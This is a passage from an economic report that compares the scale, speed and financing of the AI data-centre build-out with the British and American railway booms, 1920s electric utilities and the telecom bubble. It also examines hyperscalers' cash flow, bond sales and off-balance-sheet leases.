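| US railroads, 1870s and 1880s | 2.2–2.5% | Railroad investment, yearly average | EconoTimes; Advisor Perspectives; Ahamed |
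| US electricity, 1905–1925 | 1.1% | Electrification, yearly average | Van Nieuwerburgh |
| US cars, 1920s | no estimate | Car factories would count, car purchases would not | none |
| US telecom, around 2000 | 1.0–1.5% | Telecom investment, peak year | Advisor Perspectives; Slok; Wachter and Wachter |
| AI, 2025 | 1.2–1.4% | Hyperscalers' worldwide capital expenditure | Wachter and Wachter; Slok |
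| AI, 2026 | 2.4% | Five firms' worldwide capital expenditure, forecast | Wachter and Wachter |
| AI, 2026 | about 2.5% | All US data centres, computers and communications equipment | Furman |
| AI, 2027 | 3.1–3.4% | Hyperscalers' worldwide capital expenditure, forecast | Slok; Wachter and Wachter |

Van Nieuwerburgh claims that the AI build-out will be larger than the American canal, railroad, electrification, highway and telecom booms. His figure of 3.63% is an average for 2025 to 2032, so it is comparable with the averages in the table. It exceeds all of them, but it is mostly a projection. He estimates that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs about $41 billion and that builders will complete 183 gigawatts by 2032, for a total of $7.5 trillion. Work on a further 118 gigawatts, due after 2032, brings the total to $10.3 trillion.

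His model already assumes that builders will never finish about 227 gigawatts, more than two fifths of the capacity it covers. But it also depends on spending rising for years. If spending levelled off at 3% of GDP from 2027 to 2029, as the analysts Slok cites expect, it would have to average more than 5% from 2030 to 2032, as high as in the railroads' best year, for the eight-year average to reach 3.63%.

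### Total spending over the whole wave

A short, intense boom can cost less in total than a long, moderate one. Adding up the yearly shares gives each wave's total as a percentage of one year's GDP:

| Wave | Average share | Years | Total, % of one year's GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| US railroads, 1870–1890 | 2.24% | 21 | 47 |
| US electricity, 1905–1925 | 1.1% | 21 | 23 |
| US interstate highways, 1956–1973 | 1.6% | 18 | 29 |
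| US telecom, 1996–2003 | 1.10% | 8 | 9 |
| AI, 2024–2027, five firms | 1.95% | 4 | 8 |
| AI, 2025–2032, Van Nieuwerburgh's scenario | 3.63% | 8 | 29 |

On these figures, the AI build-out will have cost nearly as much by the end of 2027 as the telecom build-out did in eight years, but only about a sixth as much as two decades of railroad building. In Van Nieuwerburgh's scenario, AI spending matches spending on the interstate highways in less than half the time but still falls well short of spending on the railroads.

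Odlyzko wrote in 2012 that Britain's Railway Mania of the 1840s cost the equivalent of $4 trillion to $5 trillion in the American economy of that year, or roughly a quarter to a third of annual GDP. British investors put up the money in about five years.

These totals count purchases whether or not they remain in use. Much of the AI spending goes to chips that companies will have to replace within a few years, while some of the railroads' track beds and bridges lasted a century.

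### Speed

Slok argues that the change in spending's share of GDP matters more to the economy than its level, because only a change adds to growth or subtracts from it. By his figures, hyperscalers' spending rises from 1.4% of GDP in 2025 to 3.1% in 2027, or about 0.85 percentage points a year. Telecom spending rose by about 0.15 points a year at its fastest. American housing spending peaked at 6.6% of GDP in 2005, more than twice the hyperscalers' 2027 share, but rose by 0.5 points a year at its fastest.

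That comparison relies partly on a forecast and includes spending abroad. In Furman's domestic figures, which have neither problem, spending above trend rose from zero in mid-2024 to 1.3% of GDP a little over two years later, or nearly 0.6 percentage points a year. That is several times telecom's pace, but only slightly faster than housing's.

Vanguard's chart shows a narrower lead for AI. AI investment had risen by about 1.1 percentage points of GDP three to four years after its starting point, while telecom took five to six years to gain 1.2 points. Railroads and post-war car manufacturing each gained about 1.3 points in roughly five years. In Slok's series, telecom rose by only 0.4 points in the late 1990s and peaked at 1.2% of GDP. Vanguard must be counting a wider set of equipment, because a 1.2-point gain would fit Slok's series only if telecom spending began near zero.

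### Investment as a whole

Comparisons of single technologies depend on what each writer counts as part of the technology. The national accounts provide a broader, ready-made series for investment in equipment and intellectual property, which includes software and research. Li reports that this investment peaked at 11.5% of GDP in 2000. After ten years in a narrow range, it rose sharply in 2025, and in the first quarter of 2026 it was only slightly below the 2000 peak.

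The rise since 2024 was about 0.8 points. Li finds the pace comparable with that of the 1990s, but investment started from a much higher base this time, so it came close to the old record with a much smaller rise. The series alone therefore does not show that the AI boom is as large as the one that ended in 2000.

Narrower measures lead to different conclusions about whether technology investment had already set a record in 2025. Aldasoro and colleagues put all IT-related investment at 5% of GDP in mid-2025, above its dot-com peak. Fox's figure in Advisor Perspectives for the same months is 4.4%, just below a peak of 4.6% at the end of 2000. Fox counts information-processing equipment and software. Aldasoro and colleagues also count buildings (data centres and factories for chips and computers), which largely explains the difference.

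Fox also noticed that one estimate had AI data-centre spending rising by 1% of GDP between 2023 and 2025, while technology investment in the national accounts rose by only 0.4%. The analyst Jens Nordvig extrapolated that estimate from Nvidia's revenue. The gap probably arose because AI took the place of some other technology spending and some of the Nvidia chips in the estimate went to other countries. Carpinelli and colleagues add that statisticians may record some AI servers as supplies that companies use up, in which case the servers never appear as investment. Fox instead attributes the gap to the accounts excluding imported equipment from investment, but they include it there and subtract it separately as an import, as Furman describes.

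Furman's data show signs that AI is displacing other investment. Private investment other than data centres, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Adjusted for construction costs, spending on non-residential buildings other than data centres and power plants fell by 13% in a year, and spending on factories fell by 22%. Some of the fall in factory building probably reflects the end of a rush to build chip plants, which government subsidies had encouraged. Despite these falls, total business investment has reached its highest share of GDP since 1982.

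Wachter and Wachter also compare the five hyperscalers' spending with all private fixed investment in the United States. The spending rises from 3.3% of that investment in 2022 to 7.1% in 2025, 13.7% in 2026 and 19.2% in 2027, but it again includes spending outside the country. Furman's numbers give a purely domestic share of about 13%, with data centres and equipment at 2½% of GDP and all other investment at 16.1%. British railways took half of all investment in 1847, nearly four times that share. A collapse in AI spending would therefore directly affect a much smaller part of investment in America than a collapse in railway spending would have in Britain.

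### Contribution to economic growth

GDP measures production inside the country, so an imported server adds nothing to it when it arrives. If a company buys a $100,000 server and $90,000 of that goes to foreign suppliers, investment rises by $100,000, imports rise by $90,000, and GDP rises by $10,000. Furman assumes that imports make up 90% of spending on computers, 80% on communications equipment and 10% on construction. Under these assumptions, three quarters of the extra spending goes abroad.

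Imports make up about 1 percentage point of the extra spending of 1.3% of GDP. Furman simulated the build-out in FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's large forecasting model of the American economy, and found that in the third quarter of 2026 GDP was only about 0.3% higher, and unemployment about 0.1 percentage points lower, than they would otherwise have been. The model also accounts for the Federal Reserve raising interest rates when demand is strong, which holds back housing and other investment. Including the rise in share prices that accompanied the boom, which makes households richer and more willing to spend, doubles the effect on GDP to about 0.6%.

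Most of the larger claims leave imports in:

| Source | Period | Imports subtracted? | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aldasoro and colleagues | Three years from 2022 | No | 0.4 points of growth a year on average |
| Carpinelli and colleagues, spending method | First three quarters of 2025 | Yes | 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 points, about 20% of growth |
| Carpinelli and colleagues, output method | First half of 2025 | Not needed | 0.5 and 0.7 points, about 40% of growth |
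| Furman | Mid-2024 to third quarter of 2026 | Yes | GDP 0.3% higher in total |

Subtracting imports greatly reduces technology investment's contribution to growth. For the first quarter of 2025, Carpinelli and colleagues put that contribution at more than 1 point before subtracting imports and about 0.3 points afterwards. They also cite the investment bank Evercore ISI, which put the contribution for the first half of that year at 70% of growth without subtracting imports. Net of imports, technology investment contributed less than American consumers did in each of the three quarters, when consumers contributed 0.4, 1.7 and 2.4 points.

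Claims about the fourth quarter of 2025 differ even more. Van Nieuwerburgh writes in his March draft that AI investment accounted for essentially all GDP growth, while Wachter and Wachter put it at about a fifth of the 2.2% growth over the year to that quarter. The two estimates probably measure different things. Growth over a single quarter can be close to zero, in which case even a modest contribution can equal nearly all of it.

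Subtracting imports may understate the AI boom's contribution to the US economy. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States and earns high profits on them, but Asian factories make them. If the national accounts do not fully record those profits as American exports, they leave out part of the value that Americans create. The output method, which adds up what each industry produces, gives a somewhat larger figure because it also counts sales of computing services. But it overstates AI's contribution because it covers technology industries as a whole.

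Furman expects the effect of the build-out alone on GDP to stay modest. If spending above trend levels off at the 1.6% of GDP it was due to reach by the end of 2026, GDP will be about 0.45% higher at the end of 2028. If it keeps growing by half a percentage point of GDP each year, GDP will be about 0.7% higher. Neither estimate includes productivity gains from using AI, which could eventually matter far more.

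### Comparisons that hold under every definition

As a share of GDP, the AI build-out is smaller than the American or British railway boom at its peak, whichever spending is counted. Even Sacks's forecast for 2027 is 4.3% of GDP, compared with nearly 5% at the American peak, by the lower estimate, and about 7% at the British peak. Spending would have to reach about $2.3 trillion in 2027 to match Britain's share in 1847. AI spending has grown faster than telecom spending did, according to figures from Slok, Vanguard and Furman, though the margins differ widely.

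The claim that AI spending has overtaken telecom spending holds for the hyperscalers' total spending and for Furman's domestic measure. It fails only on the strictest count, which assumes that three quarters of the four firms' spending is for AI and that half of that is in the United States. That count puts AI spending at 0.9% of GDP in 2026, slightly below the lowest estimate of the telecom peak. However, no one has narrowed the telecom figures in the same way, so the comparison is unfair.

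Whether AI spending has passed the railroads' long-run average depends on what counts as AI spending. The hyperscalers' worldwide spending in 2026 is about level with that average, and the part for AI alone is below it.

AI investment has not yet matched the whole computing boom of the 1990s, which included computers, software and telecom. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that IT investment rose by roughly 2% of GDP during that boom, about twice the size of AI investment in mid-2025. The extra spending that Furman measures had reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. If it grows by half a percentage point a year after the end of 2026, it will pass 2% around the end of 2027.

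## How past waves were financed and how they ended

British railway companies in the 1840s raised most of their money by selling shares. When revenue fell short, shareholders received small dividends and the trains kept running. American railroads borrowed most of their money, so after 1873 many of them could not pay their lenders and went bankrupt. Electric utilities in the 1920s and telecom companies in the 1990s also borrowed heavily, partly from the companies that sold them equipment.

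### British railways in the 1840s

British investors had learned to trust railways from an earlier boom. In the mid-1830s companies planned to spend about £50 million on new lines but spent about £75 million. Dividends were poor at first, and in 1841 a railway paper conceded that almost any other investment would have paid better. Then traffic grew, dividends rose, and people who had kept their shares did well. In *This time is different*, Odlyzko (2010) describes this boom as a giant, wildly speculative mania that still made money for investors.

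A new railway needed an Act of Parliament, because the company needed the power to force landowners along the route to sell. Promoters submitted 63 applications in 1843 and 199 in 1844. For the 1846 session, *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) counts 562, while UK Parliament's *Fire and steam* puts the number above 700. Parliament passed 263 railway Acts in 1846.

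| Year | Miles approved by Parliament | Miles in service | Revenue per mile in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 805 | 2,240 | £3,280 |
| 1845 | 2,700 | 2,536 | £3,470 |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 3,142 | £3,300 |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 3,945 | £2,870 |
| 1848 | 371 | 5,127 | £2,560 |
| 1849 | 16 | 5,996 | £2,100 |
| 1850 | 8 | 6,621 | £2,080 |

The approvals come from Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010), except the 1849 figure, which comes from FRED's *Mileage of New Railway Lines Authorized by Parliament for Great Britain*. The other columns come from Odlyzko's *The Railway Mania* (2012).

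Parliament approved almost 9,800 miles of railway between 1844 and 1848. The network grew by about 5,300 miles between 1843 and 1852, so companies had built at most 54% of the approved mileage by 1852. They opened some of the rest later but never built about a third of the approved lines. The *Abandonment of Railways Act, 1850* (Irish Statute Book) let a company drop a line with official consent if the holders of three fifths of its shares agreed.

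Subscribers to railway shares paid a 10% deposit and promised the rest in instalments, or "calls", as construction went on. Campbell (2013), in *Deriving the railway mania*, compares these part-paid shares to derivatives, because a small payment gave the buyer the gains and losses on a whole share. For example, a buyer who paid a £2 deposit on a £20 share still owed £18. If the price of a fully paid share rose to £22, the part-paid share was worth £4, double the deposit. If the price fell to £18, the buyer lost the whole deposit. Campbell finds that the later calls pushed prices down.

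Clergymen and women supplied 1.2% of the money in the subscriber lists that Campbell and Turner examined, although satirists of the time blamed clergymen and widows for the mania. Merchants supplied 30.7%, and the largest 1% of subscribers supplied nearly a third. The lists record only the original subscribers, so they leave out anyone who later bought shares from them at a higher price. They are good evidence of who started the boom but weaker evidence of who lost most from it.

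### Forecasts and returns

Railway promoters relied on "traffic takers", who estimated a new line's revenue from the traffic on nearby roads and canals. Their estimates in the 1830s were accurate. In the 1840s they forecast profits of only about 7% of capital, down from 10–15% a decade earlier, and investors dismissed the figure as too cautious.

Returns were much lower than the planned 7%. According to Odlyzko, construction cost about 50% more than planned, running costs took 50% of revenue instead of 40%, and revenue was 30–40% lower. These errors compound. For example, a line planned to cost £100 would need £11.67 in revenue to make a £7 profit with running costs at 40%. If revenue is 35% lower, at £7.58, and running costs take half, the profit is £3.79. Since the line actually cost £150, the return is 2.5%.

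Actual dividends were close to that, falling from 7.0% of invested capital in 1847 to 2.7% by the end of 1850, according to stock exchange records used in *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?* (Campbell and Turner, 2015). The 2.7% includes the older, more profitable lines. One estimate cited in the paper puts the York and North Midland Railway's 1850 return at 10.1% on the lines it had before the mania and −0.3% on those it added. The novelist Charlotte Brontë, who owned shares in that company, wrote in 1849 that they had fallen to £20 from a peak of £120.

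In 1846, anyone could have roughly checked investors' expectations for the railway industry as a whole. Investors expected a network of at least 20,000 miles within about six years, and many seem to have hoped for annual revenue of £3,000 a mile, or £60 million in total. The railways had taken in £6 million in 1845, and the country paid about £60 million a year in tax. Railway revenue in 1852 was £15 million.

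Hardly anyone made this calculation. Critics at *The Times* and *The Economist* worried about whether Britain could find the money to build so many lines at once, and most sceptics assumed that the finished railways would be profitable. One exception was Dionysius Lardner, a popular science writer, whose 1846 survey set out the main facts, and investors kept paying the instalments due on their shares.

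Odlyzko takes this as proof that the market was irrational. *Myopic Rationality in a Mania* (Campbell, 2015) argues instead that investors forecast dividends well in the short term but not further ahead. Share prices fit a view between these two. The index that Campbell and Turner use fell from 1,984 in August 1845 to 1,623 at the end of November, and then to 673 in April 1850. Over a quarter of the fall came within the first four months, while dividends were still rising, because investors could see how many schemes were on the way. The rest took more than four years. Odlyzko objects that short-sellers (people who bet on falling prices) could have closed the gap in 1846 but didn't.

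Spending on railway construction peaked in 1847, two years after share prices did, and in 1850 it was still higher than in any year before 1845. A half-built railway earned nothing, so companies preferred to finish their lines and accept a small return.

### Why good companies expanded anyway

Campbell and Turner compare the established companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. As in the contest between four AI companies described earlier, holding back alone was too risky for any company, though all might have been better off if none had expanded.

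Campbell and Turner use the London and South Western Railway as an example. In 1843 it had the only line between London and Southampton, 80 miles long. By 1850 a passenger could go most of the way on the Great Western and change trains for the last 32 miles, a trip only eight miles longer. Campbell and Turner calculated that the established companies would have faced more competition than they actually did if they had merged but built nothing, or if they had neither merged nor built.

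Larger companies also earned higher returns on capital in 1850. This is weak evidence that expanding helped, because the sample is 17 companies and profitable companies may have found it easier to expand. The comparison of routes is stronger evidence, although it measures competition, not profit.

Many companies sold out to rivals. The average established company ran 36 miles of line in 1843 and 153 miles in 1850. After its mergers, the London and North Western had more paid-up capital than the Bank of England. Buyers often guaranteed a fixed dividend to the shareholders of the line they took over. When traffic was lower than expected, those shareholders and the companies' lenders still got their money, and the buyer's ordinary shareholders bore the loss.

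Mergers did not bring monopoly back, because so many lines now overlapped. The share of stretches between stations with no alternative route fell from two thirds in 1843 to 29% by 1850. Fares fell in every class. Passenger numbers rose by 180% during the 1840s and passenger receipts by 109%, so the average passenger paid about a quarter less.

Fraud explains less of the loss than many Victorians believed. George Hudson, the "Railway King", ran several of the largest companies and paid dividends out of money raised from new investors. But when new money dried up in the early 1850s, the main lines kept paying dividends, though smaller ones, so their profits could not all have been invented. Odlyzko blames high costs and low revenue. Dividends stayed far below their old level through 1870, and Mitchell, Chambers and Crafts (2010) found in *How good was the profitability of British railways,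 1870–1912?* that the major companies' return on capital was generally below their cost of capital after the mid-1870s.

### American railroads and the Panic of 1873

The American railroad network doubled from 35,000 miles in 1865 to 70,000 in 1872. The stock market was still small, so companies raised more than three quarters of the money by selling bonds, according to Ahamed. Many of the buyers were European.

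Debt makes a railroad more likely to default when traffic is lower than expected. Suppose two railroads each cost $10 million and expect to earn $700,000 a year. Shareholders paid for all of the first. The second sold $7.5 million of bonds at 7% and owes $525,000 a year in interest. If each earns only $400,000, the first pays a 4% dividend, while the second cannot cover its interest and defaults. British lines earned less than 4% on average after the mania, and very few of the companies that owned them had to close.

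By the autumn of 1872, barely 100 of about 350 American railroad companies were paying dividends. Many had built lines next to a competitor's or across thinly settled parts of the Midwest. War between France and Prussia had unsettled the European markets where the railroads had been selling their bonds, and the Rothschilds, then the richest bankers in the world, would handle only American railroad bonds that the US government guaranteed.

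Jay Cooke, the country's best-known banker, had promised to raise $100 million for the Northern Pacific, a railroad from Lake Superior to the Pacific coast. By the start of 1873 he had raised $14 million, and builders had laid less than a third of the track. Cooke then lent the railroad money from his own bank, much of it deposits that customers could withdraw at any time. On September 18, New York's largest banks refused to lend him more, and his bank closed. The New York Stock Exchange shut for ten days.

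Within two years of the Panic of 1873, a third of all railroad bonds had stopped paying interest. *Corporate Bond Default Risk* (Giesecke, Longstaff and colleagues, 2010) puts defaults in 1873–75 at 36% of the face value of the American corporate bond market, a far higher rate than at any point in the Great Depression.

Courts appointed receivers to run the bankrupt railroads. *Off the Rails* (Cotter, 2021) found that these receivers lacked the legal powers to keep the lines fully working, and that local banks exposed to the defaults lost deposits and made fewer loans. However, *Macroeconomic Effects of Corporate Default Crises* (Giesecke, Longstaff and colleagues, 2012) found that, over 150 years, waves of corporate default did much less damage to the American economy than banking crises did. The panic of 1873 was partly a banking crisis, because Jay Cooke's bank had put depositors' money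 into a railroad.

The railroads survived, and Ahamed estimates that the crash delayed the network's growth by about five years. Creditors usually reorganised a bankrupt company by accepting lower interest or exchanging their bonds for shares. Two more building booms ended in busts in the 1880s and 1890s. The industry consolidated nationally only after the 1890s bust, when J. P. Morgan and other bankers merged many failed lines. By 1906 seven groups controlled about two thirds of American track.

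### Electric utilities in the 1920s

Electricity looked like a safer investment than railways. A local power company usually had a monopoly in its area, a state commission set its prices, and demand rose almost every year. Lenders will let a business like that borrow heavily.

Promoters bought up local power companies through holding companies, which own shares in other companies and generate no electricity. The holding company borrowed to buy the shares, and a second holding company could then borrow to buy the first. The best-known promoter was Samuel Insull of Chicago, whose companies served customers in more than thirty states. By 1932 eight groups controlled about three quarters of the privately owned power business.

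A hypothetical example shows the weakness of this structure. A power company costs $100 million and has issued $70 million of bonds at 6%. A holding company buys all its shares for $30 million, borrowing $20 million of that at 6%.

| Power company's yearly profit before interest, $ million | Left after its own interest | Left after the holding company's interest |
|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
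| 6.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 5.0 | 0.8 | −0.4 |

When the power company's profit falls by a quarter, the holding company's profit falls by more than three quarters. If the power company's profit drops to $5 million, the holding company can't pay its lenders, although the power company can still pay its own. The structure also lets anyone with a little over half of the holding company's $10 million of shares control $100 million of power stations and wires.

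Investors found it hard to see the danger because the accounts were tangled. The Federal Trade Commission, which began investigating in 1928, found that many groups had recorded assets well above their cost. Insull's investment companies had borrowed from banks and pledged their shares as security. As share prices fell after 1929, the pledged shares no longer covered the loans, and Insull's main holding company, Middle West Utilities, went into receivership in April 1932.

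Most of the local power companies stayed in business and kept supplying their customers with electricity. The holding companies' shareholders and lenders took most of the losses. Congress then passed the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935, which reduced concentration by requiring most groups to shrink to a single connected system.

Equipment makers had helped finance power companies since the industry began. General Electric accepted bonds and shares from young utilities as payment for generators, and in 1905 it set up Electric Bond and Share to manage these holdings. That company became one of the largest utility groups in the United States.

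### Telecom from 1996 to 2002

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened American phone markets to new competitors just as fibre-optic cable was improving quickly. Capital expenditure by listed telecom service companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then fell to $49 billion in 2002 (Marciniak, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*). Level 3, one of the new carriers, was spending about $110 million a week.

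Executives justified the spending by saying that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12.5-fold a year. Odlyzko, who worked at Bell Labs at the time, found that it doubled once a year for most of the boom (IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure*). Over two years, traffic would grow nearly 160-fold at the forecast rate but only fourfold if it doubled yearly. Carriers had built far too much even though traffic was growing very fast.

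Banks, bondholders and shareholders supplied most of the money, and equipment makers lent their customers some of the rest. If an equipment maker lends a new carrier $100 million to buy switches that cost $70 million to make, it immediately reports $100 million of sales and $30 million of profit, although it has received no outside cash. If the carrier goes bankrupt after repaying $10 million, and another $20 million is recovered in bankruptcy court, the equipment maker has received $30 million for goods that cost it $70 million.

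Lucent, then the largest American maker of telecom equipment, had promised customers about $8 billion of credit by late 2000. It had agreed to lend up to $2 billion to one of them, Winstar, a carrier that sent data between buildings by radio. Winstar filed for bankruptcy in April 2001 after Lucent refused to advance it more money. Loans like these made the bust worse for Lucent, because it lost customers and the money it had lent them at the same time.

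In 2002 the research company TeleGeography estimated that only 2.7% of installed fibre was in use, but this figure exaggerates the waste. Digging a trench costs much more than the glass, so a sensible company lays many more strands than it needs at first. New equipment also let each strand carry more and more signals, so carriers needed fewer strands than they had planned. Some headline counts of networks were too high because carriers leased and swapped capacity with one another. Marciniak cites research by Hogendorn showing that overbuilding looks less extreme if one counts only the routes that companies physically owned.

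Global Crossing, which had laid undersea cables, went bankrupt in January 2002. WorldCom, the second-largest American long-distance carrier, followed in July with what was then the country's biggest bankruptcy. WorldCom had recorded billions of dollars of ordinary running costs, mainly fees for using other companies' lines, as capital expenditure. This spread the costs over many years and made the company look profitable.

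Buyers paid very little for what was left. The Singaporean company ST Telemedia got control of Global Crossing for $250 million. WorldCom shed most of its debt in bankruptcy, took the name MCI, and sold itself to Verizon in 2006. Level 3 survived a 95% fall in its share price and bought Global Crossing in 2011. Much of the fibre lay unused for more than a decade, until video streaming and other services used a lot of the surplus in the early 2010s.

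### The four booms and AI

| Boom | Companies | Main sources of money | Life of the assets | Concentration after the bust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1840s | Just over 40 operating in 1843, over 1,000 promoted | Shares, paid in instalments | Decades | Bigger companies, but fewer local monopolies |
| US railroads to 1873 | About 350 | Bonds, over three quarters | Decades | Seven main groups, but only by 1906 |
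| US electric utilities, 1920s | Thousands of local companies, a few large groups | Bonds and shares in several layers | Decades | Lower, after the 1935 Act |
| US telecom, 1996–2002 | Many new carriers | Shares, bonds, bank and suppliers' loans | Decades for fibre, years for electronics | Higher, after mergers |
| AI, 2026 | Five hyperscalers, about five leading labs, the neoclouds | Profits from older businesses, with growing debt | Years for chips, decades for buildings | Not yet known |

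The AI build-out is most like the British mania in that established companies are expanding to keep rivals out. Like telecom, it depends on forecasts of very fast growth and involves loans and investments between suppliers and customers.

The biggest difference is that hyperscalers have other businesses to fall back on, which most of the failed carriers and railroads did not. If their AI investments disappointed, they would still have advertising, retail or software, and their shareholders could take the loss through lower returns, as British railway shareholders did. Neoclouds and independent labs are closer to the American railroads, since they must keep raising money or find enough revenue to meet fixed payments.

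Supporters of the AI build-out also point out that customers are already paying. This differs from fibre in the late 1990s, when most homes lacked a connection fast enough to use it. The railways, however, also had paying customers during their boom. British railways' revenue per mile peaked in 1845, the year investors promised the most money for new lines, and fell by 40% over the next five years. High demand for existing capacity is therefore weak evidence of demand for several times as much.

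Odlyzko is also wary of the railway comparison because, as he told Harford (2025) in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, people in the 1840s at least understood how railways worked and what they were for.

### Whether society keeps what investors lose

Many people argue that booms like these are good for everyone except investors, because the bankrupt companies leave useful infrastructure behind. The economist William Nordhaus provided some support for this when he estimated that American companies kept only 3.7% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and that nearly all the rest went to customers. On that estimate, an investment could lose money for its owners and still bring society benefits worth many times its cost.

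Nordhaus's figure is an average over successful and unsuccessful innovations, so it does not show that the last investments in a boom are worthwhile. Overinvestment consists mostly of duplicate projects, such as a second railway between two cities, which saved some residents a little money on fares after the first had changed their lives.

Investors do not always lose money. Those who bought British railway shares in the 1830s and kept them did well. In the 1840s, lenders and the owners of preference shares, who received their dividends before ordinary shareholders, nearly always did well too.

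Society does not always benefit from investment bubbles either. William Quinn, a historian of financial bubbles, told Harford that paying for railways through a bubble left Britain with an inefficient network that still causes problems. Several European governments had planned theirs centrally. Odlyzko (2016) thinks planners in 1840s Britain would probably have built an even less efficient system, because few people then understood how railways affected the economy. He also considers it debatable whether the social gains from Britain's third railway mania, in the 1860s, outweighed the losses.

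A bust can also hurt people who never invested. Quinn finds that the effects are usually limited when banks have stayed out of the boom, as they mostly did in the 1840s. Banks were involved in the boom that ended in 1873, and borrowers in railroad towns were hurt. A boom's benefit to society therefore depends partly on who lent the money.

The assets left over from the earlier booms could sit unused until there was demand for them. Fibre that had been dark for ten years worked as well as new fibre when video streaming arrived, but chips lose value too quickly to sit idle that long. If equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, as Wachter and Wachter assume, it is worth 56% of its price after two years and 6% after ten. Suppose a $100 billion data centre has $80 billion of equipment, and its buildings and power supply lose 3% of their value a year. It would be worth about $64 billion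 after two idle years and about $19 billion after ten, with more than three quarters of that $19 billion in the buildings and power supply.

Marciniak adds that even the buildings may lose value if companies chose the site or signed the power contract for a single customer. If that customer fails, a utility that has built a new power line for the data centre may have to recover the cost from its other customers. Marciniak argues that companies that create this risk should bear a matching share of the cost.

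If a glut of AI chips caused rents to collapse, universities and small companies could start renting cheap computing power the same month, because anyone with an internet connection can use AI. They would have only a few years to use it, since the chips are short-lived. A crash would also leave behind trained models and research methods, which do not wear out, though newer ones soon replace them. Nobody would have to buy open-weight models from a bankrupt owner.

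Companies can also stop building data centres sooner than British companies could stop building railways, because the chips go in last. Stopping early would reduce investors' losses but also leave less infrastructure for everyone else.

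## How the AI build-out is financed

Most companies prefer to invest money they have already earned. They borrow when that runs short and sell new shares last, because outside investors know less about the business and so offer less for the shares. Economists call this the pecking order, and the hyperscalers have moved down it quickly. Until 2025 their older businesses paid for most of the data centres. Since then they have sold huge amounts of bonds, signed long leases, and helped set up separate companies that borrow in their place. Neoclouds had little cash, so they borrowed against their chips from the start.

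### Operating cash

Alphabet has reached the limit of what its own cash can pay for. Its $9.1 billion shortfall in the third quarter of 2026 came partly from a European Commission fine and from building up its stock of TPU systems for sale. But according to Fitzgerald, Alphabet's guidance implies capital expenditure of $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter. If operations bring in $42 billion again, the shortfall will be $21–31 billion.

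The combined twelve-month free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta fell from $209 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $62 billion a year later. Most of the fall came in the final quarter, since the total was still $151 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Each new twelve-month total replaces the year-earlier quarter with the latest one, so free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 must have been about $88 billion lower than in the same quarter of 2025. Another drop that large would make the total negative.

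These companies also pay dividends and buy back their own shares, and neither is deducted from free cash flow. Alphabet alone spent about $62 billion on buybacks in 2024. A company can free cash by cutting buybacks without spending less on data centres, but once it has stopped buybacks it can't cut them further.

### Corporate bonds

In October 2025 Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in six parts, with terms from five to forty years and interest rates from 4.2% on the shortest to 5.75% on the longest. Investors placed orders for about $125 billion. The bonds are a claim on the whole company, so the buyers were lending mainly to an advertising business. If AI disappoints, Meta will still owe them the money and will probably still have the advertising revenue to pay it.

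Servers last about six years, but some of the bonds that financed them mature decades later, so Meta could be paying interest in 2065 on equipment it scrapped in the early 2030s. The long maturities do protect Meta from having to refinance in a bad year.

The five largest hyperscalers sold just over $100 billion of bonds in 2025, according to BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expects hyperscalers to sell more than $305 billion in 2026, about 8% of all bonds issued by investment-grade companies (those that rating agencies consider unlikely to default). If chipmakers and data-centre operators are counted too, AI-related borrowing exceeds that of some large governments, including Britain's.

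The US Federal Reserve's figures look much larger than the Bank of England's. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that borrowing tied to advanced computing passed $680 billion by October, against $130 billion in all of 2023. Its share of investment-grade borrowing by non-financial companies rose from under 6% to about 31%. The Fed counts many more borrowers than the Bank of England and compares their debt with a smaller total, so the Bank's 8% and the Fed's 31% can both be right. Neither figure is complete, because even the Fed's broader count leaves out the most private kind of debt sale, as *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026) explains.

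### Leases

When a company leases a data centre, the landlord borrows the money to build it. The landlord's lenders look at who has promised to pay the rent.

In December 2025 the landlord Hut 8 announced a 15-year lease on a 245-megawatt data centre in Louisiana, worth $7 billion in total, or about $467 million a year. The tenant is Fluidstack, a young cloud company, and Anthropic will use the computing power. Google agreed to cover the rent if Fluidstack fails to pay. Hut 8 expected banks to lend up to 85% of the project's cost, which few banks would do if only a start-up had promised to pay the rent.

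Google has provided credit support for a building it neither owns nor rents. The Fed says such arrangements let strong companies support weaker projects "without having an immediate, direct effect on the balance sheets" of the stronger companies. It also counts more than $1 trillion in leases that Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle have signed but that have not yet begun.

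### Separate companies with private debt

In October 2025, the same month as its $30 billion bond sale, Meta moved Hyperion, its data-centre campus in Louisiana, into a new company. Funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of the company and Meta owns 20%. The company sold about $27 billion of bonds privately, most of them to the fund manager Pimco, at 6.58% interest with final repayment in 2049. Meta will rent the campus from 2029, for four years at first, with options to extend.

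Three features keep almost all of this debt off Meta's balance sheet. Meta owns only a minority of the company that borrowed, the initial lease is short enough to count as ordinary rent, and Meta has given a residual value guarantee instead of promising to stay. Under this guarantee, if Meta leaves during the first 16 years and the campus is then worth less than an agreed amount, Meta pays the difference up to a cap. Accounting rules require a company to record such a guarantee as a liability only if it will probably have to pay. Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) puts Meta's guarantee at $28 billion and the recorded liability at zero.

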